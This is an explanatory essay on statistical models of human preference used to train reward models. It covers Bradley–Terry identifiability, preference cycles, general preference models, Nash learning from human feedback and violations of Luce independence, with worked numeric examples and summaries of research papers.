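Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D many times, with each item winning some comparisons, but never compare across the two pairs. The data then can't show whether A and B are better than C and D. If B wins a single comparison against C, raising the scores of A and B together always increases the likelihood, so the scores have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of that win is 73.1 percent if B's score is 1 higher than C's, 99.3 percent if it is 5 higher and 99.995 percent if it is 10 higher. If C wins a second comparison with B, the estimate becomes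 finite, with B and C equal.

Calculating scores from attributes relaxes this condition, because comparisons of different responses then provide evidence about the same weights. Two responses can get scores on a common scale even if no chain of comparisons connects them. But comparisons can determine an attribute's weight only if the compared responses differ in that attribute. If both responses in every pair are equally long, no number of comparisons will determine the weight on length. Zhu and colleagues' error bound therefore limits the error only in directions in which the compared responses differ.

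Scores can still grow without limit, because if some set of weights predicts every verdict correctly, doubling them all makes every verdict more probable. This is another reason to train reward models for only one pass over the data.

### Why large gaps are hard to measure

If A wins 198 of 200 comparisons, the odds are 99 to 1 and the estimated gap is 4.60. Winning 199 instead would raise its win rate from 99 to 99.5 percent, the odds to 199 to 1, and the gap to 5.29. The same half-point increase from 50 percent would add only 0.02 to the gap. One careless click can therefore change a large gap by 0.7. With β at 0.1, that changes the odds between the two responses in the optimal policy by a factor of more than 1,000.

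A small error in a win rate p produces an error 1/(p(1−p)) times as large in the reward gap. This factor is 4 at 50 percent and 101 at 99 percent, so measuring the gap to the same accuracy takes about 25 times as many comparisons at 99 percent as at 50 percent.

The same factor appears in an error bound in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* by Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), who conclude that raters should compare responses with relatively close scores. Zhu and colleagues' bound contains a similar factor that depends on the largest gap their model allows. It is about 150 if that gap is 5 and 22,000 if it is 10. These are worst-case bounds, so actual errors can be much smaller.

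Very close pairs aren't ideal either, because their verdicts are nearly coin tosses. Suppose a response's score is one attribute multiplied by an unknown weight. The information that a comparison gives about the weight is then proportional to

d² · σ(d) · (1 − σ(d)),

where d is the score gap. This is largest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92 percent of the time. A comparison with a gap of 0.5 gives less than a seventh as much information, and one with a gap of 8 gives about a twentieth.

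### A leaderboard and a reward model

Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by people's comparisons of their answers. Both use Bradley–Terry, but reward modeling typically has far fewer comparisons for each item it scores. The leaderboard data they cite cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appears in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses have N/2 comparisons.

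If each option has its own score, the number of random comparisons needed to estimate N scores grows at least in proportion to N log N. Ignoring constants, that is about 630 comparisons for 130 models, and the leaderboard has far more. For 100,000 responses it is about 1.15 million, but a dataset that puts each response in a single pair would have only 50,000. It would also fail Ford's condition, because no comparison connects one pair with another, and each pair is compared only once, so one of its responses never wins.

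The purpose of a reward model is to score new responses, whereas a leaderboard only has to score models that have been compared. A reward model's usefulness therefore depends on whether the network can use features of the text to generalise from the compared responses to new ones.

### When a network recovers the true scores

Sun and colleagues proved that a network can do this under conditions they give in a longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). They assume that another model has converted each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of d numbers, and that the true score is a function of this embedding. A small network learns the function from the comparisons.

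As the number of comparisons grows, a reward network's predicted win probabilities converge to the true ones if several conditions hold. The true reward function must be smooth, so that similar embeddings have similar scores, and the comparisons must seldom have win probabilities close to 0 or 1. The network's weights must be bounded, and only a limited number can be nonzero. Training must bring the loss close to its lowest possible value. Under these conditions, the score differences also converge to the true ones over most of the embedding space, so the network recovers the scores there up to an added constant.

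The guaranteed rate is very slow when embeddings are long. Apart from logarithms and constants, the bound on the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks in proportion to

n^(−k/(k+d)),

where k is larger for smoother functions and for data with fewer near-certain comparisons. With k = 4 and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, halving this term would take about 2^251 times as much data. Real embeddings probably vary in far fewer independent ways. Zhu and colleagues say that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a low-dimensional surface. So I would read the theorem as showing that the method has the right target, not as an estimate of how much data it needs.

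The theorem also doesn't help if the embedding leaves out something raters care about. It describes accuracy on responses like those raters compared, whereas tuning searches for responses with unusually high scores.

Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which the maximum likelihood estimate converges by their measure of error, but a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 in average reward, however many comparisons there are. Their measure gives little weight to rarely compared responses, so large errors in those responses' scores barely affect it. For example, if a mediocre response appears in only one comparison and wins it, its score can be far too high, and more comparisons of other responses won't correct it.

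A pessimistic method scores each policy at the low end of its plausible range, which penalises responses the data cover poorly. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy arguably serves a similar purpose.

### Fitting rankings whole or in pairs

Some datasets contain rankings, which give more information per prompt than single comparisons. If raters follow Plackett–Luce, splitting each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, still gives the right scores. Zhu and colleagues proved that fitting whole rankings is more accurate than splitting them when there is enough data. In their simulations with up to 500 rankings, fitting whole rankings had a smaller error than splitting them as the data grew, and the advantage was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

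Splitting rankings into pairs still comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst-case accuracy, as Hajek, Oh and Xu showed in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*. It also relies on a weaker assumption than fitting whole rankings does, because it requires only that each pair follow Bradley–Terry. It can therefore still give the right scores if raters build their rankings from the worst response up, whereas fitting whole rankings generally would not.

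### When the right order is enough

A developer can improve a model's answers without tuning the model by generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n selection, only requires scores that put the responses in the right order, so any increasing function of the true score would give the same choice.

Sun and colleagues therefore propose order consistency as the goal of reward modeling. A reward model r̂ is order-consistent with the true reward r if, for any two responses i and j with different true scores,

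(r̂_i − r̂_j) · (r_i − r_j) > 0.

This requires a weaker assumption about raters than Bradley–Terry does. Raters only have to be right at least half the time, and more often as the gap between the true scores grows.

If raters choose the better response more than half the time on every pair, a model that matches as many of their verdicts as possible will, given unlimited data and enough capacity, order every pair correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the verdicts must also order most pairs correctly. Their guarantee is less useful here because it is better than chance only if the model agrees with more than 98.4 percent of verdicts, and InstructGPT's reward models matched about 72 percent.

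One alternative to Bradley–Terry splits each comparison into two examples, labeling the winning response 1 and the losing response 0. A standard classifier learns to predict the label from a single response, and its predicted log-odds serve as the score. The classifier thus estimates how often a response wins against the opponents it typically faces, rather than against a particular opponent.

In the earlier example with strengths of 9, 3 and 1, A wins 82.5 percent of its comparisons, B wins 50 percent and C wins 17.5 percent if each is compared equally often with the other two. The classifier's scores would be 1.55, 0 and −1.55, which are in the right order but further apart than Bradley–Terry's 2.20, 1.10 and 0.

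A classifier that learns win rates can rank responses in the wrong order if some face harder opponents. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D, each 75 percent of the time, and raters make 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of C with D and 20 of B with C. B wins 40 of its 120 comparisons and C wins 80 of its 120, so the classifier would put C above B. Bradley–Terry accounts for the strength of the opponents and puts B above C.

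### The 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 training runs. They used three small open models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without fine-tuning on example answers, and took prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. In place of human judges, they used existing reward models, called golden reward models, and treated their scores as true. They then generated noisy verdicts from these scores using the logistic curve. Raising the choice precision λ from 0.5 to 10 reduced the share of wrong verdicts from 38 to 5 percent.

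Three kinds of reward model were trained on embeddings of the responses: a Bradley–Terry network, a classifier network and a classifier built from decision trees. The golden model then scored the response that each one rated highest among 500 new responses to a prompt.

The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their performance also fell less as the share of wrong verdicts grew, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the verdicts were wrong.

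The simulated raters followed Bradley–Terry exactly, so even a network trained with the correct choice model can be worse than a classifier at picking responses when judgments are noisy and data is limited. The experiments tested only best-of-n selection, so they don't show that classifier scores would work as well for KL-penalized tuning. The simulated errors were also independent, whereas people often share biases.

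The researchers also found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The longer paper's explanation is that responses to different prompts tend to have a wider range of scores, and raters are more often right when the two scores are further apart. If the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/λ, raters choose the better of two random responses 67.5 percent of the time. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to 77.8 percent.

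To test this, the researchers had a golden model score ten responses to each prompt. When they paired the two middle responses, comparisons within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, and adding comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. Cross-prompt comparisons helped much less when they paired the best response with the worst. The score gaps in random pairs were about as small as those in the middle pairs, so ordinary datasets may contain many comparisons that are too close to be informative.

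Comparing responses to different prompts would also link the prompts' arbitrary zero points, but it's less clear what people would mean by saying that a poem is better than an answer about tax. A golden model can always score both, but if its developers trained it only on comparisons within prompts, the differences between its scores on different prompts don't come from anyone's judgment.

### When the differences matter

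The result of KL-penalized tuning depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The table shows the optimal policy for several sets of scores that rank A, B and C in the same order, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

| Scores for A, B and C | Best-of-n choice | Tuned policy's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20, 1.10, 0 (Bradley–Terry) | A | 69.2%, 23.1%, 7.7% |
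| 7.20, 6.10, 5 (5 added to each) | A | 69.2%, 23.1%, 7.7% |
| 4.39, 2.20, 0 (doubled) | A | 89.0%, 9.9%, 1.1% |
| 1.55, 0, −1.55 (classifier) | A | 79.5%, 16.9%, 3.6% |
| 2.20, 2.10, 0 (B raised) | A | 49.5%, 45.0%, 5.5% |

Raising β to 2 would undo the doubling, but no value of β makes the last row match the first. An order-consistent reward model can therefore pick the best response every time in best-of-n selection and still produce the wrong policy when a developer uses it for tuning.

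In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test for when ambiguity about the reward matters. For a given kind of data, they find all the reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if all of these functions lead to the same result.

When an agent acts in a sequence of steps and earns a reward at each one, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the agent also earns a bonus for randomness, doubling the rewards changes the optimal policy because the bonus becomes relatively less important. This second case resembles KL-penalized tuning, and the two are equivalent for a single choice when the reference policy gives every response the same probability.

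Comparisons without noise reveal only which of two total rewards is larger. That is enough to find the best single response to a prompt, but not to choose between actions with uncertain results, because the agent may have to weigh a guaranteed middling outcome against an even chance of a good or a bad one. A language model with limited capacity faces a similar problem if improving its answers to one prompt makes its answers to another worse.

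With logistic noise and a known λ, unlimited comparisons also reveal the size of the differences in reward. For agents that act in steps, some ambiguity remains if raters compare only complete runs. Adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting an equivalent amount for leaving it changes the reward function, but not how any two runs from the same starting point compare. Comparing short clips removes this ambiguity, because a clip can end before the agent leaves the state.

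Skalse and colleagues caution that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, which real raters are unlikely to match perfectly. For example, very lopsided win rates imply smaller gaps under normal noise than under logistic noise.

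## When preferences do not fit one scale

If every response has a single latent score, the win rates for different pairs constrain one another. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60 percent of the time and B to C 80 percent of the time. Stochastic transitivity, which adapts the idea of a consistent ranking to noisy choices, sets a minimum for how often they should prefer A to C. It has three versions of different strengths, and each applies whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time.

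| Condition | How often A must beat C | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least half the time | 50% or more |
| Moderate | At least as often as the less lopsided of the two pairs | 60% or more |
| Strong | At least as often as the more lopsided of the two pairs | 80% or more |
| Bradley–Terry | Log-odds of the two pairs add up | Exactly 85.7% |

Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V both satisfy all three conditions. In each model, two of the pairwise probabilities also determine the third, which is 86.3 percent under Case V. Thurstone's general law, which allows unequal dispersions and correlated impressions, guarantees the moderate condition but not the strong one.

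Raters can break the strong condition without being confused if one response is a flawed copy of another, as in an earlier example. If C is B with a typo, B might beat C 95 percent of the time, while A, which takes a different approach, beats B 55 percent of the time and C only 57 percent. Bradley–Terry predicts 96 percent for A against C. The scores still put the responses in the right order, but the gaps between them are the wrong size. When raters break the weak condition, their majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking can match all of them.

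### A cycle that no scores can fit

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. Every response wins half its comparisons, so the maximum likelihood scores are all equal and the model predicts 50 percent for every pair. Its average loss is log 2, or 0.693. A model that predicted the true rate for each pair would have a loss of

−(2/3) log(2/3) − (1/3) log(1/3) = 0.637.

Over 1,000 comparisons, the difference makes the verdicts more than 10^24 times as probable under the better model. A larger network can't remove this difference as long as it gives each response one score.

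The equal scores also depend on comparing all three pairs equally often. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proved that a fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the data. If the true preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, data from a different policy therefore gives different scores.

Suppose the policy produces C half the time and A and B a quarter of the time each. The fitted scores are then about 0.17 for B, 0 for C and −0.17 for A. B scores highest because it beats C, the most common response. A policy tuned on these scores with β at 0.1 would produce B about 71 percent of the time. If the developer then collected new comparisons from the tuned policy, A would get the highest score because it beats B. Repeated rounds of training could keep cycling through the three responses indefinitely.

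### Whether people's preferences form cycles

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In each pair, they chose the partner who was better on two of the three qualities.

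May's students judged each pair only once, so some of their cycles may have been noise. Across the three pairs, the group's choices split 39 to 23, 57 to 5 and 33 to 29. If every student had made each choice independently at those rates, about 19 would have produced the same cycle by chance.

Amos Tversky dealt with this in 1969 by repeating the choices. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and he expected people to choose the larger prize. Between the two extremes the difference was obvious, and he expected them to choose the better chance. Eight students judged each pair 20 times, and most showed the predicted cycle. But he had selected them because they had shown signs of it in a preliminary session, so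 the result doesn't show how common such cycles are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober challenged the interpretation in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person whose majority choices form a cycle may never have held a cyclic preference and may instead have switched between consistent rankings. Someone who ranks the options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third and C, A, B the rest will produce the two-in-three cycle above.

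This explanation can be tested. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so a mixture of such rankings must satisfy

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) + P(C beats A) ≤ 2.

The two-in-three cycle is exactly at this limit, and a cycle in which each option beat the next 70 percent of the time would exceed it. Regenwetter and his colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the supposed violations were consistent with mixtures of transitive rankings.

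Their argument supports the view that people are consistent, but not the use of a single score, because Bradley–Terry fits the two-in-three cycle equally badly whatever produced it. If raters switch between rankings, a developer could instead model several sets of scores and the weight on each, but even that will fail if raters' preferences really are cyclic.

### Cycles in votes and in AI judges' verdicts

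Pooling different people's choices can create a cycle even when each person is consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three raters each hold a different one of the three rankings listed above. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

How often majority preferences form a cycle depends on the population. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulates populations by randomly drawing the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6 percent of these populations had a majority cycle. Real raters share many standards, which should make cycles rarer among responses of clearly different quality.

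*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena. The win rates between the selected models didn't fit any complete ordering. GPT-4 was still a Condorcet winner, meaning that it beat each of the others more than half the time. Some of the disorder may come from sampling error, since chance alone produces a cycle in a quarter of cases when three models are equally good.

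AI judges make it easier to study cycles within one rater, because a researcher can ask the same judge about every pair. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three models as judges of long answers to questions. GPT-4o produced cycles in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3 percent, though all three models now have successors. A judge that answered at random would produce a cycle about half the time, because the test leaves out cases in which the first two verdicts already rule one out.

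*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found cycles at a rate of only 2 percent in one set of labels from GPT-4o, and more in a weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B. Asking judges to reason before comparing two responses made them more accurate but more prone to cycles, so a judge with fewer cycles isn't always better. Rates from different papers aren't directly comparable. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts judgments as circular if a judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C a tie.

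A judge's verdicts can form a cycle because of the order in which responses are shown rather than their content. The same 2025 study found that GPT-4o tends to favour whichever response comes first. If the pairs were shown as A–B, B–C and C–A, a judge that always chose the first response would produce a cycle. Showing each pair in both orders would remove this cause, whereas rewording the instructions seems to do little. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with limited success.

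Regenwetter's explanation may also apply to language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines models that face the same choices repeatedly and attributes cycles in the combined results to a mixture of consistent orderings. Repeated samples from one AI judge can therefore resemble answers from different members of a small population.

These studies show that cycles occur in pooled votes and in AI verdicts, but the rates are modest and the cycles often have a simpler explanation than cyclic values. The studies offer little evidence about how often one person's judgments of text form a stable cycle.

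### Giving each response more than one number

A model can represent cycles if it reads both responses together and predicts the winner directly. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many responses, because 100 responses form 4,950 pairs. The predicted winner can also change with the order in which the model reads the two responses.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoided both problems by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version of their general preference model, each response has two numbers, which place it at a point on a plane. If A is at (a₁, a₂) and B at (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that a rater prefers A are

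g · (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁),

where g is a positive scale that the network calculates from the prompt. Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the order of presentation can't matter. The network reads each response once, and comparing two responses afterwards takes only a little arithmetic.

If the points lie on a circle of radius 1, the expression equals g times the sine of the angle from A to B. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then beat one another in a cycle. With g at 0.8, the log-odds are 0.8 × 0.866, or about 0.693, so each response beats the next about two times in three. If the points instead lie on a line, at positions (r, c) for some constant c, the log-odds reduce to a constant times r_A − r_B, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

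Longer lists combine several such planes. Zhang and colleagues proved that enough planes can reproduce any pattern of log-odds between a finite number of responses. Statisticians have developed the same idea separately. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2025) limit the number of dimensions to make estimation practical and report that their model outperforms Bradley–Terry in simulations and on real data.

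To test their general preference model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues took AI-written ratings of responses for honesty, helpfulness and two other qualities, and changed the quality from one pair to the next. A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The model predicted every verdict correctly in all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry was right between 50 and 63 percent of the time. A single score can't do much better, because any ranking gets at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle right. The test shows that the model can learn cycles, but not that raters produce them, because the researchers built these cycles themselves.

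On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses, the general model improved accuracy from 74.9 to 82.3 percent with a 2-billion-parameter network, and from 90.6 to 91.9 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. The test consists largely of separate pairs with a known better answer, and a single score could in principle rank those pairs correctly. The improvement may therefore come from easier training or a more flexible output layer rather than from representing cyclic preferences.

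The results for tuned policies are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues used each kind of model to tune Llama 3 8B, then had GPT-4-turbo compare its answers with reference answers. The table shows results from the final round of their own tuning method with the 8-billion-parameter models.

| | Bradley–Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 38.6% | 41.5% |
| Win rate corrected for length | 40.4% | 39.0% |
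| Average length in tokens | 1,969 | 3,249 |

AI judges tend to favour long answers, and Bradley–Terry was ahead after the correction for length. The same was true in the final round of the three other comparisons with this judge.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier methods went wrong by averaging the model's planes into one number before tuning, which lets the policy improve on whichever quality has the largest numbers and neglect the others. Their method measures how well a response does against other samples in each plane, rescales the results so that every plane has the same spread, and then adds them up. If one plane starts to dominate, the method reduces that plane's weight and raises the KL weight β.

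With the same starting policy and 8-billion-parameter preference models, they report a length-corrected win rate of 56.5 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Answers were also shorter, at 1,600 tokens against 1,893. This is a large improvement, although the team was testing its own method and used a small model from 2024. The method differs from the Bradley–Terry version in its rescaling, monitoring and preference model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dropping the single score. The method also still adds the planes together at the end, so each response gets one number relative to the group it was sampled with.

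### Policies that no rival beats

If preferences form a cycle, developers need a different definition of the best policy. Munos and colleagues proposed treating the choice of policy as a game, an approach they call Nash learning from human feedback. Two players each pick a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers their policy's response. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any rival. If both players pick such a policy, the game is at a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by switching.

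Consider a lopsided cycle. The table gives the probability that the response in each row beats the response in each column.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 65% |
| C | 80% | 35% | 50% |

If all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model gives C the highest score because of its large win over A. But a policy that always answers C loses 65 percent of the time to one that always answers B. The equilibrium policy mixes the three responses so that each wins exactly half the time against the mixture. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins are 20 points for A over B, 30 for B over C and 60 for C over A, so the policy gives C, A and B in the ratio 2:3:6. B appears 55 percent of the time and C, the top scorer under Bradley–Terry, only 18 percent.

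Germain Kreweras described this rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 as a voting method. The method, now called maximal lotteries, chooses a winner at random with these probabilities. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Munos and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of human preferences, but that holds only when there is a cycle. If 51 percent of raters prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the equilibrium is to answer A every time. A later section discusses how well such a policy serves raters on average.

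In practice developers add the usual KL penalty for each player. The game then has a single equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(w(y)/β) / Z(x),

where w(y) is the probability that response y beats a response drawn from π itself, and Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the RLHF solution with a win rate in place of the score. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it with the quantal response equilibrium, an idea economists use for players who choose with noise. If the reference policy is uniform, the formula is Luce's rule with win rates as utilities.

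Using win rates limits the effect of a strong preference, as IPO does. If 90 percent of raters prefer A to B and these are the only responses, w(A) exceeds w(B) by 0.4. With β at 0.1, that difference multiplies A's odds by e^4, or about 55, compared with 3.5 billion under Bradley–Terry.

Maximizing average score and maximizing win rate can favor different policies even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses of strengths 9, 2 and 1, where a response's score is the natural log of its strength. One policy always gives the middle response, and another gives the best a third of the time and the worst two-thirds of the time. The mixed policy has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.69, but the policy that always gives the middle response beats it 50.5 percent of the time. The example requires some limit on the policy, which would otherwise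 always give the best response. Under such a limit, a developer has to decide whether the size of a preference matters or only how often a response wins.

### What the game costs

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a score. A policy that trains against its own latest version can circle the equilibrium without reaching it, just as the best reply to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A. Only the average of all past policies converges, and using that average means storing and running many language models, which takes a lot of memory and compute.

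Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by training against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. It draws one response from the current policy and one from the blend, and uses the preference model's comparison of the two as the reward. In the idealised case where the policy can set every probability freely, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) object in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that this isn't the equilibrium of the raters' actual preferences. Their method solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats, which in theory leads to the equilibrium without a penalty.

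Munos and colleagues tested 12 versions of their approach on summarising Reddit posts, with the large language model PaLM 2 as the judge. Five beat a policy tuned with ordinary RLHF, the best of them in 59.8 percent of comparisons. The weakest version, which trained only against the fixed starting model, won 14.8 percent. The researchers say the experiment isn't meant to show that either approach is superior, because the two relied on different learned models and a fair comparison would also have to judge the quality of those models.

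A preference model that takes two responses also has practical disadvantages. Best-of-n selection requires only n scores with a reward model, but a pairwise model requires a tournament, and a cycle in the preferences can leave it without a winner. A pairwise model also gives developers no score for filtering a dataset or tracking a policy's progress. General preference models reduce the computation needed for comparisons, but they still can't provide a single ranking when none fits the preferences.

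### When raters judge decisions instead of summed reward

A single score can also fail because it represents the wrong quantity. In *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), Bradley Knox and colleagues disputed Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people compare clips by their total reward. They proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are, including what those decisions make possible afterwards.

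Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching a goal that is five steps away. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal, and in another three steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that raters will be evenly split, even though nearly anyone would prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues replace total reward with regret, the amount lost by not acting in the best possible way. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

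V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that the robot could still earn from a given position. V is 10 − 5 = 5 at the start. The first clip ends two steps from the goal, where V is 8, so its regret is 5 − (−3 + 8) = 0. The second ends eight steps away, where V is 2, so its regret is 5 − (−3 + 2) = 6. Putting the difference in regret into the logistic curve gives a 99.8 percent chance that a rater prefers the first clip.

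They tested the idea by asking people to compare short vehicle paths in a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted the choices better than total reward did, and the reward functions learned with it produced behaviour that matched people's preferences better. The method is harder to use, because V depends on the reward function the developer is trying to learn. Each change to the estimated rewards changes the best course of action and therefore every regret.

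In a later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox and colleagues asked what happens if people judge by regret but the developer fits the usual model. The network then learns approximately how much worse each action is than the best one available. Choosing the action with the highest learned value is still correct, but adding these values up as rewards is riskier, because a small positive error on a repeated action could reward an agent for never finishing the task.

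When a language model writes one complete response to a prompt, comparing responses by regret is equivalent to comparing them by score. The regret of a response is the best possible score minus its own score, and the best possible score is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The two measures can differ when raters compare parts of a longer process, such as a few turns of a conversation or some of an AI agent's steps. A careful opening that hasn't yet produced anything may then deserve the higher rating, even though its total reward so far is lower.

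## When the set of options changes the choice

Even when preferences between pairs fit one scale perfectly, they don't determine what raters would choose from a larger set. Luce's rule predicts those choices by assuming Luce independence, which means that adding a new response reduces each existing response's probability of being chosen by the same proportion.

### Near-duplicates, similar options and decoys

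Debreu objected in 1960 that a near-duplicate takes share mainly from the option it resembles. Transport economists retell his example with buses. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Drivers have no reason to switch, so half of commuters should still drive, and a quarter should take each bus. But Luce independence keeps the ratio of drivers to blue-bus riders at 1 to 1, and the two buses are equally attractive. The model therefore predicts that each option gets a third of commuters, which means a third of drivers switch to a bus.

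Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, give a version with words. A chatbot guesses people's favourite pet, and people are evenly divided between dogs and cats. Under Luce's rule, adding "feline" to "dog" and "cat" cuts the share for dogs from a half to a third. They argue that preferences for text can't satisfy Luce independence, because almost every message has virtual equivalents.

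In 1972, Amos Tversky described a more general similarity effect, in which a new option takes share mainly from the options most like it. In his theory, called elimination by aspects, people pick a feature at random, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option is left. A commuter who first looks for privacy discards both buses, while one who first looks for a low price discards the car and then chooses between two buses that differ only in colour.

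In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported an effect in the opposite direction. They added a decoy, an option clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. Suppose response A is accurate but dry, and response B is lively but less accurate. A decoy could be drier and slightly less accurate than A, but still more accurate than B. Few people choose such a decoy, but adding it makes people more likely to choose A, the option it most resembles.

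A random utility model can't produce the decoy effect if its scores and noise distribution stay the same when options are added. In such a model, someone who picks A from three options values it above both of the others, so they would also have picked it over either one alone. Adding an option can therefore never raise A's share. Near-duplicates are less of a problem for these models because correlated noise can account for them.

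A choice can reasonably depend on the set of options. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a polite guest who won't take the last apple from a basket, but would take the same apple if there were another beside it. Raters can also learn from the other options. If responses A and B give different dates for a battle, a third response with the same date as B might make a rater doubt A.

### Luce independence and Arrow independence

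Economists use the phrase "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for several conditions. The best known, from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, requires a group's order of two options to depend only on how its members order those two. Arrow independence restricts a method of combining rankings, while Luce independence restricts the probabilities with which a person or population chooses from different sets.

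A Bradley–Terry reward model's predictions always satisfy Luce independence, because its scores don't change with the set of responses on offer. But the scores can depend on which other responses were in the training data. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), adding a third response to the data made the tuned policy switch from the majority's choice to the other original response. This violates Arrow independence, which a later section discusses.

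Luce called his axiom a natural probabilistic formulation of Arrow's principle. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proved that this description fits a different condition Arrow also studied, which concerns a single chooser. Under that condition, someone who picks A from a large set will also pick A from any smaller set that still contains it. A person follows Luce's axiom exactly when the options they have some chance of choosing from each set satisfy this condition and the ratios between those options' probabilities stay the same from set to set.

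### What pairs cannot show

A direct test of Luce independence compares the ratio of A's choice probability to B's in at least two different option sets. A dataset of pairs doesn't allow this test, because the only set containing both A and B is the pair itself.

Pairwise comparisons can rule out Luce independence even without data on larger sets. In the cycles of the previous section, the three pairwise ratios cannot all hold at once, so at least one would have to change when raters saw all three responses. But pairs that fit Bradley–Terry are compatible with any pattern of choices from larger sets. The bus example violates independence, yet its pairs fit Bradley–Terry perfectly because commuters are evenly split on each one.

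In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues proved a similar result for normal noise that may be correlated, as in Thurstone's general law. For any three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average scores and correlations give the same pairwise win rates. Suppose three responses are equally good on average and equally variable, and the first two resemble each other. The table shows how often raters would pick the third.

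| Correlation between the two similar responses | Any pair | Third response chosen from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38.5% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 44.9% |
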